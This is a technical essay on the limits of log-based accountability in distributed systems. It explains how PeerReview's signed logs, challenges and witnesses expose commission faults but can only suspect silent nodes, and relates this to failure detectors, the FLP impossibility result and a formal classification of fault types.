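# Silence, missing records and unverifiable inputs as limits of log-based accountability

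## What a log can prove, and why a late message looks like a missing one

In distributed computing, an accountable system keeps records that can show which machine broke the rules and convince outsiders of it. The usual record is a tamper-evident log, which lists what a machine has sent and received in such a way that anyone who alters an old entry contradicts something the machine has already signed. Engineers have built such logs for file servers, peer-to-peer networks and, more recently, AI agents. The logs work well against a machine that sends something it should not have sent, but much less well against one that stays silent, leaves events out of its log, or records a false report from the outside world. Part of the explanation comes from work in the 1980s, before these logs existed, on networks where a dead computer and a slow one look the same.

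Suppose a client asks a storage server for 8 units of space. The server's program allows it to either grant all 8 or queue the request until enough space is free. If the server replies with a grant of 5, the client has evidence of a fault, because no working copy of the program would send that reply. If no reply ever arrives, the client has only an unanswered request, which could also happen with a working server if the network drops a packet or the queue is long.

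*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) uses a small protocol of this kind to introduce its accountability system, also called PeerReview. Every participant, or node, has its own signing key and manages 10 units of some resource. A client sends REQUEST_k, waits for GRANT_k, does its work and then sends RELEASE_k. The server keeps a number N, which starts at 10. When a REQUEST_k arrives and N is at least k, the server sends GRANT_k and subtracts k from N; otherwise it stores the request for later. When a RELEASE_k arrives, the server adds k to N. In what follows, B is the server, and A and C are its clients.

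B can commit two kinds of fault. A commission fault is sending a message, or a combination of messages, that no correct node would send. An omission fault is failing to send something that a correct node would have sent. *The Fault Detection Problem* (Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, 2009) defines the two in nearly those words. Failing to acknowledge or record a message is also an omission fault.

### How the log is built

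B signs each message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The scheme assumes that nobody can forge a signature. But a signed GRANT_5 proves little by itself, because A may have sent a REQUEST_5 that B was answering. To show that B is at fault, somebody has to establish what B had received before it sent the grant, and in what order.

That is the log's job. Each entry has a sequence number s_k, a type t_k (such as SEND or RECV) and a content c_k. PeerReview ties the entries together with a hash function H, which turns data of any length into a short string in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same result. The hash of entry k is

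h_k = H(h_(k-1) || s_k || t_k || H(c_k)),

where || means writing one item after another. Since h_(k-1) goes into h_k, a change to entry 2 also changes the hashes of entries 3, 4 and all the rest.

The chain alone would not stop B from changing an entry and recomputing every hash after it, so B also signs pairs (s_k, h_k) and gives them to others. Each signed pair, called an authenticator, commits B to entry k and everything before it. An authenticator takes up only 156 bytes in the 2007 implementation. Every message carries one from the sender, covering the SEND entry, and every acknowledgment carries one from the receiver, covering the RECV entry, so each side has evidence that the other logged the exchange. B also cannot invent incoming messages, because a RECV entry must include the sender's authenticator.

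PeerReview gives each node a set of witnesses, other nodes that collect its authenticators and check its log. A fault may go unnoticed unless at least one machine among the node and its witnesses is correct. To check B's log, a witness starts a reference copy of B's program from a recent snapshot, replays the logged inputs and compares the results with the outputs B logged. This works only if the program is deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same outputs. Nobody has to write a formal specification of correct behaviour, since the program serves as one.

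### Thirteen units out of ten

Suppose C asks for 5 units and gets GRANT_5, then A asks for 8 and gets GRANT_8 before C has released any. B has now promised 13 units but has only 10. The fault can be detected only by combining both clients' evidence, because each client received what it asked for, and a server with 10 free units could have granted either request alone.

It comes together at B's witnesses, to which A and C forward the authenticators they have received. A witness picks the ones with the lowest and highest sequence numbers and requests every entry in between. With acknowledgments left out, the replay goes like this:

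| Entry in B's log | What the reference copy does | Free units |
|---|---|---|
| RECV REQUEST_5 from C | Produces GRANT_5 | 5 |
| SEND GRANT_5 to C | Output matches | 5 |
| RECV REQUEST_8 from A | Stores the request, produces nothing | 5 |
| SEND GRANT_8 to A | No such output: mismatch | 5 |

The log segment and B's own authenticator now form a proof that any third party can check by running the same replay. PeerReview permanently marks B as exposed.

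B might try to avoid detection by keeping two logs, one for its dealings with A and another for its dealings with C. Each would look correct. But B has signed authenticators from both, and no single chain of entries can contain hashes from two different branches, so the fork itself proves a fault. B also could not forge a RELEASE_5 between the two grants, because it would need C's signature. If C really did send a RELEASE_5, B can show that signature to refute a dishonest client's accusation.

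This argument doesn't depend on timing. The contradiction is in what B signed, so a court or an auditor could check it a year later and get the same result. But B still has one way to avoid being caught, which is to ignore the witness's request for the entries. The witness then has two authenticators and their hashes, but not the log entries between them, so it has nothing to replay.

### When nothing arrives

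In the second story, all 10 units are free, A sends REQUEST_8, and no reply arrives. The request may have been lost, B may be overloaded, or B's reply may be delayed by a congested link. B may also be ignoring A on purpose. In each case, A's log shows the same SEND entry with nothing after it.

The difference depends less on the harm done than on whether B has signed anything. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2006) gives the example of a node that should grant a request. If the node denies the request, it is "detectably faulty", because its reply contradicts its program. If it acts as though the request never arrived, it is only "detectably ignorant". A gets no storage in either case, but only the denial provides evidence against the node.

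The same problem arises with clients. If C takes its 5 units and never sends RELEASE_5, it delays everyone behind it in the queue, but the protocol sets no limit on how long C may work. There is no "smoking gun", as Haeberlen and colleagues put it, because the release may still arrive later. What a server or client can conclude from waiting depends on what it may assume about timing.

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) distinguishes three kinds of network by their limits on message delay. In a synchronous network, the delay has a fixed upper bound, usually written Δ, which the participants know. (A second bound limits how much faster one processor can run than another.) In an asynchronous network, messages between working machines eventually arrive, but their delay has no upper bound. Partially synchronous networks lie between these two, and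 the paper defines two versions. In one, a bound exists but the participants don't know its value. In the other, they know the value, but the bound holds only from some unknown moment onward, called the global stabilization time. Before that moment, messages may arrive late or not at all.

If Δ is 2 seconds and a correct server needs at most 1 second to acknowledge a message, then in a synchronous network A can wait 5 seconds and conclude that B is faulty if no acknowledgment has come. In an asynchronous network, no wait is long enough to justify that conclusion. In a partially synchronous network, which is probably closest to the internet on an ordinary day, message delays eventually stay within Δ, but A doesn't know when that period begins. Even if A knows that Δ is 2 seconds, any finite silence is therefore consistent with a correct server whose messages were delayed before the network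 stabilized.

Dwork and colleagues treat a late message as a network failure, separate from processor faults. They reject setting a generous time limit and declaring every processor that misses it faulty, because if the limit is too low, all the processors could soon count as faulty, including those working correctly.

Even in the synchronous case, where A can be certain after 5 seconds that B failed to acknowledge its request, A has no document that proves it to C. C did not observe the messages between them, so it cannot tell a true complaint from an invented one unless it can send B the same request and wait for a reply itself.

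### Why no protocol can wait for certainty

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that in an asynchronous network, where message delay has no bound, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that processes ever reach consensus if even one of them may stop. Each process starts with a 0 or a 1, and every working process that decides must decide on the same value. A protocol that always picks 0, whatever the inputs, does not count. The result holds even if the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once and no process cheats.

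The proof's strategy is to construct a sequence of events that keeps the outcome undecided forever. A state of the whole system is called bivalent if the outcome can still be either 0 or 1.

First, some starting state must be bivalent. Suppose instead that every starting state were already bound for one value, 0 or 1. The states can be arranged in a chain so that each differs from the next in only one process's input. Somewhere in that chain, a state bound for 0 sits next to a state bound for 1, and the two differ only in the input of one process, p. If p takes no steps, the other processes must still decide, because the protocol has to tolerate one dead process. They have received no messages from p, so they can reach the same decision from both states. One of the two states was therefore not bound for its value, which contradicts the assumption.

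Next, from any bivalent state, and for any pending message delivery e, some sequence of steps includes e and ends in another bivalent state. Otherwise there would be two states, one step apart, such that performing e in the first settles the outcome at 0 and performing e in the second settles it at 1. If that step and e happen at different processes, their order makes no difference, so the outcomes cannot differ. Both must therefore happen at the same process. Suppose again that this process pauses. The others have to decide without it, since it may have crashed. But if it is only slow, it can resume with steps that lead to 0 or with steps that lead to 1, and whatever the others have decided is wrong in one of those cases.

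If we repeat that second argument forever, giving every process its turn and delivering the oldest messages first, we get a run in which every process keeps working and every message arrives, but no process ever decides.

Both halves of the proof stop one process and show that the rest can neither wait for it nor safely go on. The theorem is about agreement, not directly about logs or blame. Fischer and colleagues also state that it does not rule out consensus in practice, but that achieving it requires more realistic timing assumptions or a weaker demand, such as a decision with probability 1. Dwork and colleagues found, for example, that 2t + 1 processors can reach consensus despite t omission faults when communication is partially synchronous. In an asynchronous network, no number of processors is enough to guarantee consensus if even one may crash.

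### Suspicion that can be withdrawn

A system that cannot be certain which processes have crashed can still work with guesses, provided it treats them as guesses. Chandra and Toueg (1996) formalized this approach in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*. In their model, each process has a local failure detector, a module that lists the processes it currently suspects of having crashed. The detector can add a process by mistake and later remove it, and the lists at two processes may differ.

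Such a detector is judged by its completeness, which is how well it catches crashes, and its accuracy, which is how well it avoids false suspicions. Strong completeness means that eventually every correct process permanently suspects every crashed process. Weak completeness requires only that at least one correct process does so for each crashed process. Completeness is not useful on its own, because a detector that always suspects every process satisfies it. Strong accuracy means that no process is suspected before it crashes, while weak accuracy means that at least one correct process is never suspected. Both forms of accuracy also have an "eventual" version, which allows any number of false suspicions up to some unknown time.

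The two completeness properties and four accuracy properties combine into eight classes of detector. Chandra and Toueg reduce these to four by showing that processes can turn weak completeness into strong completeness, without losing accuracy, by sending each other their lists of suspects. They also prove that the weakest combination, weak completeness with eventual weak accuracy, is enough for consensus if a majority of processes are correct.

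The standard way to build such a detector is with time-outs. Every process regularly sends an "I am alive" message. If A hears nothing from B for, say, 2 seconds, it puts B on its list. If B's message arrives after 3 seconds, A takes B off the list and lengthens the time-out, perhaps to 4 seconds. In many real networks, the time-out eventually becomes long enough and the mistakes stop. In a truly asynchronous network, the mistakes may never stop, because delays can keep outgrowing the time-out. The impossibility theorem rules out any other scheme that would always work.

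For accountability, what happens to a suspected node matters as much as how it came to be suspected. Chandra and Toueg insist that a correct process must be able to keep following its specification even when all the others wrongly suspect it. In a consensus algorithm that assumes only the weakest class of detector, a faulty detector can delay a decision forever, but it cannot make two processes decide differently. Isis, a toolkit for fault-tolerant systems from the same period, instead forced a wrongly suspected process to crash, which made the suspicion true. That may be tolerable when the suspect is a spare replica, but it is a poor model for deciding who is to blame.

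### From crashed nodes to silent ones

All of this assumes that a failed process stops. A malicious server can instead send "B is alive" every second while ignoring every REQUEST from A, and a detector that checks only for "alive" messages will never flag it.

Researchers soon moved on to failures of this sort, called Byzantine, in which a faulty node may do anything, including sending messages designed to mislead. Malkhi and Reiter (1997) proposed a detector for processes that an intruder has corrupted. The detector can report a correct process as faulty or a faulty one as correct, but they showed that consensus is still possible if it satisfies certain properties. Doudou, Garbinato and colleagues (1999) studied the case of the server that only sends signs of life. They call a process mute when it stops sending the messages its algorithm requires, even if it keeps sending "I-am-alive" messages.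 They specified a muteness detector and built one under partial synchrony.

A muteness detector has to know when a message is due, which is hard to determine in the storage protocol. If C holds 5 units, B is right to leave A's REQUEST_8 in the queue, but A cannot see the queue. A missing GRANT_8 therefore doesn't by itself indicate that B is mute. A missing acknowledgment is stronger evidence, because a correct server must acknowledge every message whatever the state of its queue. This is one reason PeerReview requires acknowledgments.

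*Byzantine Fault Detectors for Solving Consensus* (Kihlstrom, Moser and Melliar-Smith, 2003) covers a wider range of detectable misbehaviour. According to Haeberlen and colleagues, its setting assumes that every node relays each message to all the others when it first receives it. It also assumes that processes know when to expect messages from one another. These conditions suit a consensus protocol, where every node takes part in every round, much better than a storage server, where C is not involved in B's grant to A and would not know to expect it. The detectors also produce suspicions without evidence, so a node that receives an accusation has to trust the accuser or check for itself.

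PeerReview combines the two traditions. It marks a node that has not answered as "suspected", a status it can revoke, and marks a node as "exposed" only when there is proof against it. A node that does not answer is thus the first limit of log-based accountability, and the one the theory of the 1980s and 1990s explains best.

A log can also omit events. Exchanging authenticators forces B to record its dealings with correct nodes, because those nodes hold signatures that would expose a gap. It does not force two faulty nodes to record their dealings with each other. Suppose C sends B a second request while still holding the units from its first, which the client program forbids, and B conceals the request. A sees only a proper GRANT_8 some time later and has no evidence against C. An event that never produced a message leaves even less of a trace.

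The last limit is an input that nobody can check from the log. Haeberlen and colleagues mention a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Its log can be complete and its hash chain intact, and replay will match every entry because the reference copy starts from the same false reading. Someone needs a second weather station nearby or a satellite image to catch the error.

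## 2006 to 2007: PeerReview's answer to nodes that do not respond

Suppose A complains to the other nodes that B never acknowledged its REQUEST_8, and B claims that no such request arrived. C, which saw none of this, cannot tell whether A never sent the request, B received it and is lying, or the network lost it. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel call this a "he-said-she-said" situation in *Practical accountability for distributed systems*. Their solution is for A to give the signed request to C, which sends it to B again and sees for itself whether B acknowledges it.

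PeerReview accepts two kinds of evidence against a node. One is a proof, such as a signed log that fails replay, which anyone can check without the accused node's help. The other is a challenge, a request that a correct node could always answer. Anyone who doubts a challenge can send it to the accused node and wait for a response. In the 2006 design described by Haeberlen and colleagues, a node that gets no acknowledgment after several tries broadcasts its message to all the other nodes, which then challenge the silent node. The 2007 version sends the challenge to the silent node's witnesses instead.

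### Two kinds of challenge

A challenge has to carry enough evidence to convince any correct node that B, if it were working properly, would be able to answer.

An audit challenge is a request for part of B's log. It consists of two authenticators signed by B, say for entries 40 and 52. A node that checks the two signatures knows that either entries 40 to 52 all exist or B is faulty. A correct B answers by sending the log segment, whose hashes link the first authenticator to the second.

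B answers a send challenge by acknowledging a message. The challenge contains the message, here A's REQUEST_8, and the sequence number, previous hash and signature that A attached to it. The challenge doesn't show whether B has already received the request, but B can answer it either way. B can resend its earlier acknowledgment if it has received the request, or accept and acknowledge the request now if it hasn't.

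Haeberlen and colleagues list every kind of evidence in an appendix to the longer version of the 2007 paper, with a test for each:

| Evidence about B | Contents | Valid if |
|---|---|---|
| Audit challenge | Two authenticators | B signed both, and the second has the higher sequence number |
| Audit response | A log segment | B signed it, and its hashes match both authenticators |
| Send challenge | A message | B is the addressee |
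| Send response | Two consecutive authenticators | B signed both, and the second covers B's acknowledgment |
| Proof of inconsistency | An authenticator and a log segment | B signed both, and they give different hashes for the same entry |
| Proof of invalid behaviour | A snapshot and a log segment | B signed the segment, the snapshot matches it, and replay fails |

Nodes throw away evidence that fails its test. A node then marks B as exposed if it holds a valid proof, as suspected if it holds a valid challenge without a valid response, and as trusted in all other cases.

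### B never acknowledges the request

All 10 of B's units are free, and A sends REQUEST_8. After several tries without an acknowledgment, A marks B as suspected and sends a send challenge to B's witnesses. The witnesses check the challenge and forward it to B. If B doesn't respond to them either, they also mark B as suspected.

The other nodes learn of this by regularly asking B's witnesses for open challenges, though in practice a node only needs to ask about the nodes it deals with. C fetches A's challenge this way and marks B as suspected. If B later sends C a message, C replies with the challenge. C marks B as trusted again once B has answered all pending challenges.

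Going through the witnesses helps if the only problem is a bad link between A and B. A witness may be able to reach B by another route, get the acknowledgment and pass it back to A.

If B answers, its acknowledgment proves that it logged the request, and the next audit will cover what it did afterwards. If B stays silent, every correct node eventually suspects it and keeps suspecting it until it answers. But no node can expose B, because B has signed nothing that contradicts its program.

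### B acknowledges the request but never grants it

In the second variant, B acknowledges REQUEST_8, logs it as entry 41 and then does nothing about it. To keep interacting with C, B logs C's REQUEST_2 as entry 42 and acknowledges it.

At the next audit, a witness replays the log. The reference copy receives REQUEST_8 with 10 units free and produces GRANT_8, but the next entry in B's log is C's request. B's signature on entry 42 commits it to this history, so the witness has proof, and B's status changes permanently to exposed. The missing grant is evidence because B kept signing entries after the point where the grant should have been.

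Whether replay can detect a missing message depends on how precisely the program specifies what happens next. If a program uses time-outs, the log records the time of each event so that the time-outs occur at the same points during replay. But replay cannot detect a missing message if the program sets no deadline for sending it. A client that never sends its RELEASE_5, for example, can pass every audit for months. Haeberlen and colleagues make a similar point about deadlock, where nodes wait for each other forever. The storage protocol allows deadlocks, so a detector cannot attribute one to any node. If the designers changed the protocol so that only a violation could cause a deadlock, the same detector would find the violator.

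The 2007 paper includes an experiment that comes close to this second variant. It used a video streaming system in which each client has to forward some of what it receives to other clients. There were 100 clients with two witnesses each, and one client tried to avoid its share of the work. When it used a "Silent" strategy and forwarded nothing, the others exposed it and stopped sending it content. Replay should produce this result if a client acknowledges incoming video and its log shows no forwarding.

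With a "Reluctant" strategy, the same client forwarded content only when its witnesses challenged it. It still received most of the stream in time, and nobody exposed it. But it sent more traffic than an honest client, because it still had to forward everything and also had to answer constant challenges. PeerReview can therefore deter a node that always gives in at the last moment, but it produces no proof against that node.

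### B acknowledges the request and then goes silent

In the third variant, B acknowledges REQUEST_8 and then stops communicating altogether. Its last signed entry records that it received the request. The witnesses have an authenticator for that entry, which A forwarded to them, and an older one from the previous audit. They send B an audit challenge for the entries in between, get no answer and mark B as suspected.

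This variant differs from the second by a single log entry. If B handed over its log, the log would end with a request that a correct server would be about to grant. A correct server that lost power at that moment would have the same log, so the witnesses cannot count it as a violation. They could expose B only if it signed one more entry that was not the grant.

B could therefore clear itself for a while by answering the audit and doing nothing else. It would have no open challenges, and A would still have no storage. But once somebody sent B another message, B would have to log and acknowledge it. Without an earlier grant in the log, the new entry would expose B. The 2006 paper describes a node in this position as facing a challenge that it cannot answer "except by providing a signed confession". To avoid ever providing one, B has to stop dealing with everyone, including C.

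If B comes back after a week and makes GRANT_8 its next entry, it can answer every challenge, and the others will trust it again. The log is the same whether B spent the week offline with a broken disk or its operator held A's request back on purpose.

### What a false accusation achieves

A dishonest node A could try to use challenges against a correct node B. An invented audit challenge won't work, because it has to contain two authenticators signed by B, which A can't forge. If the authenticators are genuine, B has the log entries and can send them.

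A could also complain that B ignored a request that A never sent. B then accepts, logs and acknowledges the request, so the accusation only delivers the message. A has also committed itself, because the message carries A's authenticator. B's witnesses get this authenticator from B's log and pass it to A's witnesses, who will expect a matching SEND entry in A's log.

The number of accusers does not matter in PeerReview if the accused node can answer their challenges. In a reputation system such as EigenTrust, which scores the members of a file-sharing network, a group of malicious nodes can ruin a correct node's standing by denouncing it together. An accuser in PeerReview can still cause extra traffic and perhaps a short period of suspicion, since some nodes may see the challenge before the response. PeerReview does not guarantee that correct nodes will always trust each other. According to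 the 2006 paper, a correct node's status can change from trusted to suspected and back, for example when messages take a long time.

### Isolation without a verdict

PeerReview reports a node's status to the application, which decides how to respond. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that correct nodes communicate only with nodes they don't suspect, which isolates a silent node until it complies. In the video system, the clients and servers upstream of a suspected client stop sending it content, and the clients downstream look for another source.

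B can end the suspicion at any time by answering, and nobody has to decide whether B was malicious, overloaded or cut off. Exposure, by contrast, is permanent, which is acceptable only because it requires a proof.

Other nodes isolate a correct node with a broken link just as they would a malicious one, for as long as the problem lasts. That seems acceptable in a storage or video network, where a node that cannot acknowledge messages is of little use to the others. Isolation also comes too late to prevent some kinds of harm. Haeberlen and colleagues say that accountability alone isn't enough where a fault has irrecoverable effects, such as deleting every copy of a file or dispensing cash from a machine.

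### The exact guarantees

PeerReview's guarantees cover only faults that affect a correct node, directly or indirectly. A message is *observable* if a correct node receives it, or if it influences a chain of messages that ends at a correct node. A node is *detectably faulty* if it sends an observable message and the history behind that message either violates the node's program or conflicts with the history behind another of its observable messages. A node is *detectably ignorant* if it isn't detectably faulty but never acknowledges at least one message from a correct node.

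PeerReview then guarantees completeness in two parts:

- Eventually, every correct node suspects every detectably ignorant node forever.
- If a node is detectably faulty with respect to a message, then eventually every correct node exposes, or forever suspects, that node or one of its faulty accomplices.

It also guarantees accuracy in two parts:

- No correct node suspects another correct node forever.
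- No correct node ever exposes another correct node.

The accomplices are the nodes that the faulty message affected along the way. C's forbidden second request, sent while C still holds the units from its first, shows why one of them may be blamed. This time B logs the request and later acknowledges a message from A, which is correct. B's authenticator now covers C's forbidden request, and B's witnesses request its log.

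If B hands it over, they find C's authenticator and forward it to C's witnesses, who can audit C. If B removes the entry, the hashes no longer match, which exposes B. But if B refuses to answer, they cannot get C's authenticator from B. Everyone then suspects B forever, and C may go undetected. According to the 2006 technical report, a detectably faulty node "might never be detected", although some faulty node will be. The report argues that this is acceptable because the faulty nodes lose a member in each such case, so a finite number of them can affect correct nodes only for a finite time.

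Completeness also requires enough witnesses. If up to 10 percent of 1,000 nodes may be faulty, each node needs 100 witnesses to be certain that at least one machine in the group is correct. If the operators accept a one-in-a-million chance that some node has only faulty witnesses, each node needs only 9, according to the formula in the 2007 paper. The smaller number weakens completeness, because PeerReview may miss a fault, but it still never exposes a correct node.

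PeerReview guarantees only that a silent node will be suspected. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge in the introduction to the 2007 paper that PeerReview "cannot expose a faulty node that ignores some messages" if the node never sends anything a correct node would not send.

In another PeerReview experiment, three nodes in a peer-to-peer email system held all the full copies of an object and tried to censor it. When a client asked for the object, they replied that it did not exist. PeerReview exposed them after the first false reply, the system made new copies from an archive, and later lookups succeeded. If the three nodes had ignored the lookup, the other nodes could at most have suspected them.

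### With a known limit on delay

In a synchronous network, C could challenge B with A's request. If B didn't answer within the known time limit, C would know that B was faulty without having to trust A. Any other node that doubted C could run the same test.

PeerReview requires only that a message between two correct nodes eventually arrives if the sender retransmits it often enough. A correct node can therefore eventually answer every challenge, so nobody suspects it forever. Under the stronger assumption that communication and processing times are bounded, Haeberlen and colleagues say that false suspicions eventually stop altogether.

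The 2007 paper also describes a simplified design called FullReview, in which a trusted party passes every message to all nodes instantly and in the same order. Every node can then see that B received REQUEST_8 and has not sent GRANT_8. Until the grant arrives, the other nodes still only suspect B, because instant delivery guarantees that the request reached B but doesn't limit how long B may take to process it.

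### How suspicion expires

Logs grow without end, so nodes eventually have to delete old entries. In the 2007 design, each node may discard entries older than a fixed age, which should be at least several months. An exposed node stays exposed, because others can check the proof against it without the deleted entries. But a suspected node may become trusted again, because an audit challenge stops being valid once a correct node could have deleted the requested entries.

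A patient attacker could exploit this. B could grant 13 units out of 10, refuse to hand over its log and wait for the challenge to lapse. But it would have to stay silent for nearly the whole retention period, so if nodes keep their logs for six months, B could do this at most about twice a year. Correct nodes are therefore guaranteed to suspect an ignorant node "forever" only if the system never truncates its logs.

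The more lenient 2006 proposal was to keep entries for perhaps a month and discard old evidence with them, so that even a node with a proof against it could eventually return. Alternatively, the remaining nodes could first vote to revoke its certificate. In 2007, Haeberlen and colleagues proposed that a human operator occasionally look for nodes that had long been under suspicion and revoke their certificates or refuse to renew them. That would close the gap, but the operator would be expelling a node because of a long silence, without the proof that exposure requires.

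### Messages that never arrive

The guarantee for correct nodes depends on messages eventually arriving. In *PeerReview re-evaluation for accountability in distributed systems or networks*, Xiao and Xiao (2012) object that some messages on the real internet never arrive. They argue that PeerReview then loses both completeness and accuracy, and they identify six possible errors.

*P-Accountability* (Xiao, Xiao and Wu, 2017) lists every possible error. A node can be correct, faulty or ignorant, and another node can mark it as trusted, exposed or suspected. Three of the nine combinations are accurate: trusting a correct node, exposing a faulty one and suspecting an ignorant one. The other six are errors, but one, exposing an ignorant node, never happens because nobody has the evidence to do it.

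They also calculate how often a message is lost for good. Let p be the chance that any single transmission fails, and w the number of witnesses. The direct message from A to B fails with probability p. A challenge through a witness has to make two trips, so it fails with probability p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p). For the message never to arrive, the direct attempt and all w detours must fail, which gives

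P = p × [p(2 − p)]^w.

With two witnesses, that is about 1 message in 2,100 at a loss rate of 5 percent and about 1 in 39 at 20 percent.

These numbers assume a single attempt on each route, but PeerReview keeps retrying. If each hop gets three attempts, a 5 percent loss rate falls to about 0.01 percent and the formula gives a tiny result. Ordinary packet loss is therefore a weaker objection than a long outage, during which every retry fails. If B's own connection is down, all the routes fail at once, which the formula does not account for because it treats losses as independent.

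Permanent message loss does break part of the accuracy guarantee. The proof that nobody suspects a correct node forever depends on the node's answer reaching its accuser. The proof that nobody ever exposes a correct node relies instead on signatures, deterministic replay and the fact that a correct node never uses the same sequence number twice. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless count the exposure of correct nodes among the errors, because part of a log may go missing during an audit. Under the 2007 rules, an incomplete log segment is an invalid response, which should lead only to suspicion.

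They also claim that any permanent message loss will eventually leave the whole system "entirely non-accountable", because the errors accumulate. This seems too strong, since a node can withdraw a suspicion as soon as a valid answer gets through.

Xiao and Xiao propose a variant called Message loss Tolerant PeerReview, which gives wrongly marked nodes a second chance to clear themselves. In their simulations, it scored 31.9 percent better on average than the original, by their own measure of system accountability. The second chance helps only if the node's connection recovers.

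The 2017 paper adds a method for wireless networks in which messages travel through a chain of relays. A relay that drops a message and leaves it out of its log may pass if audited alone. But relays also acknowledge messages to each other, so the previous relay may hold a signed receipt. If the final acknowledgment doesn't come, the sender asks the first relay for its log entries about the message and checks them, the first relay does the same with the second, and so on until one fails the check. This can prove a relay guilty if it signed a receipt. If it never acknowledged the message, its neighbour is in the same position as A was with B, but the search has narrowed to one link.

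### Witnesses that skip the work

The second objection concerns the witnesses. In *FullReview*, Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2014) argue that PeerReview isn't resilient to selfish nodes, which try to get the most out of a system without contributing their share.

Such nodes can avoid much work and traffic by quietly skipping the audits they owe as witnesses. In the 2007 file-server test, where each server had two witnesses, throughput fell to about a third because every server had to replay the requests of two others as well as handle its own. When the load came in bursts and the servers could postpone the audits, they recovered nearly all of the lost throughput. In the email system, five witnesses per node raised average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

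PeerReview has no good way to catch a witness that skips its audits. Replay checks a node's application program, such as the storage server, but the auditing software runs in a separate module, and the definition of a detectable fault does not cover that module's behaviour. A witness that never audits node B sends no false message about B. It only fails to report a fault, which is also what the other nodes would see if B were honest. The 2007 design avoids this problem by assuming that at least one machine among a node and its witnesses is correct, where "correct" includes doing the audits. This assumption is more plausible for servers under one administrator than for strangers' home computers.

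Diarra and colleagues respond with their own protocol, FullReview, which is unrelated to the simplified 2007 design of the same name. It adds incentives for nodes to follow the protocol, and they prove that doing so is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no node can gain by deviating while the others comply. They tested it on a video-style multicast system and on onion routing, a method of anonymous communication, and report that it detects faults even when nodes are selfish, with a small additional overhead over PeerReview.

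The equilibrium addresses laziness, since a lazy node responds to incentives. It gives less protection against a witness that will keep B's fault hidden even when doing so leaves it worse off, or against nodes that agree to deviate together. In those cases, an accountable system still needs at least one witness that does its job.

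## 2009: The proof that an omission leaves no self-contained evidence

PeerReview can suspect a silent node but cannot expose it, a limit that applies to any detector in an asynchronous network. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov proved that every fault in such a network belongs to one of four classes, and that no detector, however it keeps its records, can catch the faults in two of them. A detector can catch omission faults, but only by making accusations that it may later have to withdraw.

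The detector extends any algorithm, such as the storage protocol, with extra messages for detecting faults, while leaving its original behavior unchanged. Every correct node repeatedly reports which nodes it currently classifies as faulty. The network eventually delivers every message, with no limit on the delay, and nobody can forge a correct node's signature.

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov say that a node "exposes" the nodes on its list, but it can later remove them. Their term therefore corresponds to suspicion in PeerReview, not to exposure, so "accuse" will be used here for putting a node on the list.

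A detector must meet two main conditions. Completeness requires that after a fault, some correct node eventually accuses one of the suspects in every report it makes. Accuracy requires that a correct node leave every other correct node out of infinitely many of its reports. This is a weak form of accuracy, since a correct node could be accused, cleared and accused again without end. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov say they had to weaken the condition to make the problem solvable in an asynchronous network.

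### The adder that reports 23

In the paper's main example, nodes F and H should each send a number from 1 to 10 to node D, which adds the two and sends the result to node K. K receives 23. Two correct nodes could produce at most 20, so at least one of the three is faulty. But K has many possible explanations:

| F sends | H sends | D reports | Faulty nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 23 | D |
| 18 | 5 | 23 | F |
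| 7 | 16 | 23 | H |
| 11 | 12 | 23 | F and H |
| 7 | 38 | 23 | H and D |
| 12 | 5 | 23 | F and D |
| 81 | 19 | 23 | F, H and D |

In the example, F actually sent 12 and H sent 5, so F broke the rules and D also added wrongly. K sees only the 23, which is the same in every row.

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov describe what a node knows as a set of such possibilities. An execution is a complete history of what every node received and sent. A fact is a set of executions, and a node knows the fact if what it has seen guarantees that the real execution is in the set. When K receives the 23, it can discard all executions in which D never sent that number. Combining two facts means keeping only the executions in both sets. If at least one of D, F and H is faulty in every remaining execution, K has established that the group contains a faulty node.

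K cannot convince another node just by telling it what K knows, because K might be lying. K needs evidence, which the paper defines as a message that no one could receive unless the fact were true. D's signed 23 is evidence that D sent 23. If D sends K a message that includes F's signed 7, that message is evidence that D received the 7. The paper's results allow only these two kinds of evidence, that a node sent a message or that it received one.

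### Facts that nobody can sign

A positive fact is that a node sent or received a particular message, and a negative fact is that it did not. Suppose F sends 7, H sends 5, and D never sends K a result. K can detect that no result has arrived, but it cannot prove this to an outsider. It could sign a statement saying so, but the signature would prove only that K made the claim, because a dishonest K could sign the same statement after receiving D's result. Even an honest statement would be out of date if the result arrived a second later.

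To define the four classes, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov suppose that a group of correct nodes, C, pools everything it knows. (C no longer refers to the storage client.) Let e be the real execution. Then φ+(C, e) stands for the positive facts for which the group has evidence, and φ±(C, e) adds the negative facts.

They then test whether the facts leave room for innocence. The expression π(A, Z, X) stands for all executions of the algorithm A that fit the facts Z and in which every node in X is correct. If this set is empty, somebody in X must be faulty. With N for the set of all nodes and S for a set of suspects that contains at least one faulty node, the classes are:

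| Class | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Non-observable | π(A, φ±(C, e), N) ≠ ∅ | All the facts fit an execution in which every node is correct |
| Ambiguous | π(A, φ±(C, e), N) = ∅, but π(A, φ±(C, e), C ∪ S) ≠ ∅ | Some node must be faulty, but all the suspects could be correct |
| Omission | π(A, φ±(C, e), C ∪ S) = ∅, but π(A, φ+(C, e), C ∪ S) ≠ ∅ | A suspect must be faulty, but the positive facts alone do not establish it |
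| Commission | π(A, φ+(C, e), C ∪ S) = ∅ | The positive facts alone establish that a suspect is faulty |

Every fault fits exactly one row of the table. Requiring fewer nodes to be correct or ignoring some of the facts can only add executions to the set. Each set in the table therefore contains every execution in the sets tested above it.

We can adapt the adder example to produce each class of fault. Suppose F, H and D collude, F sends 7, H sends 5, and D reports 13. This fault is non-observable to K, because a correct F could have sent 8. A false input typed at a node's own terminal is also non-observable if some correct execution would include that input.

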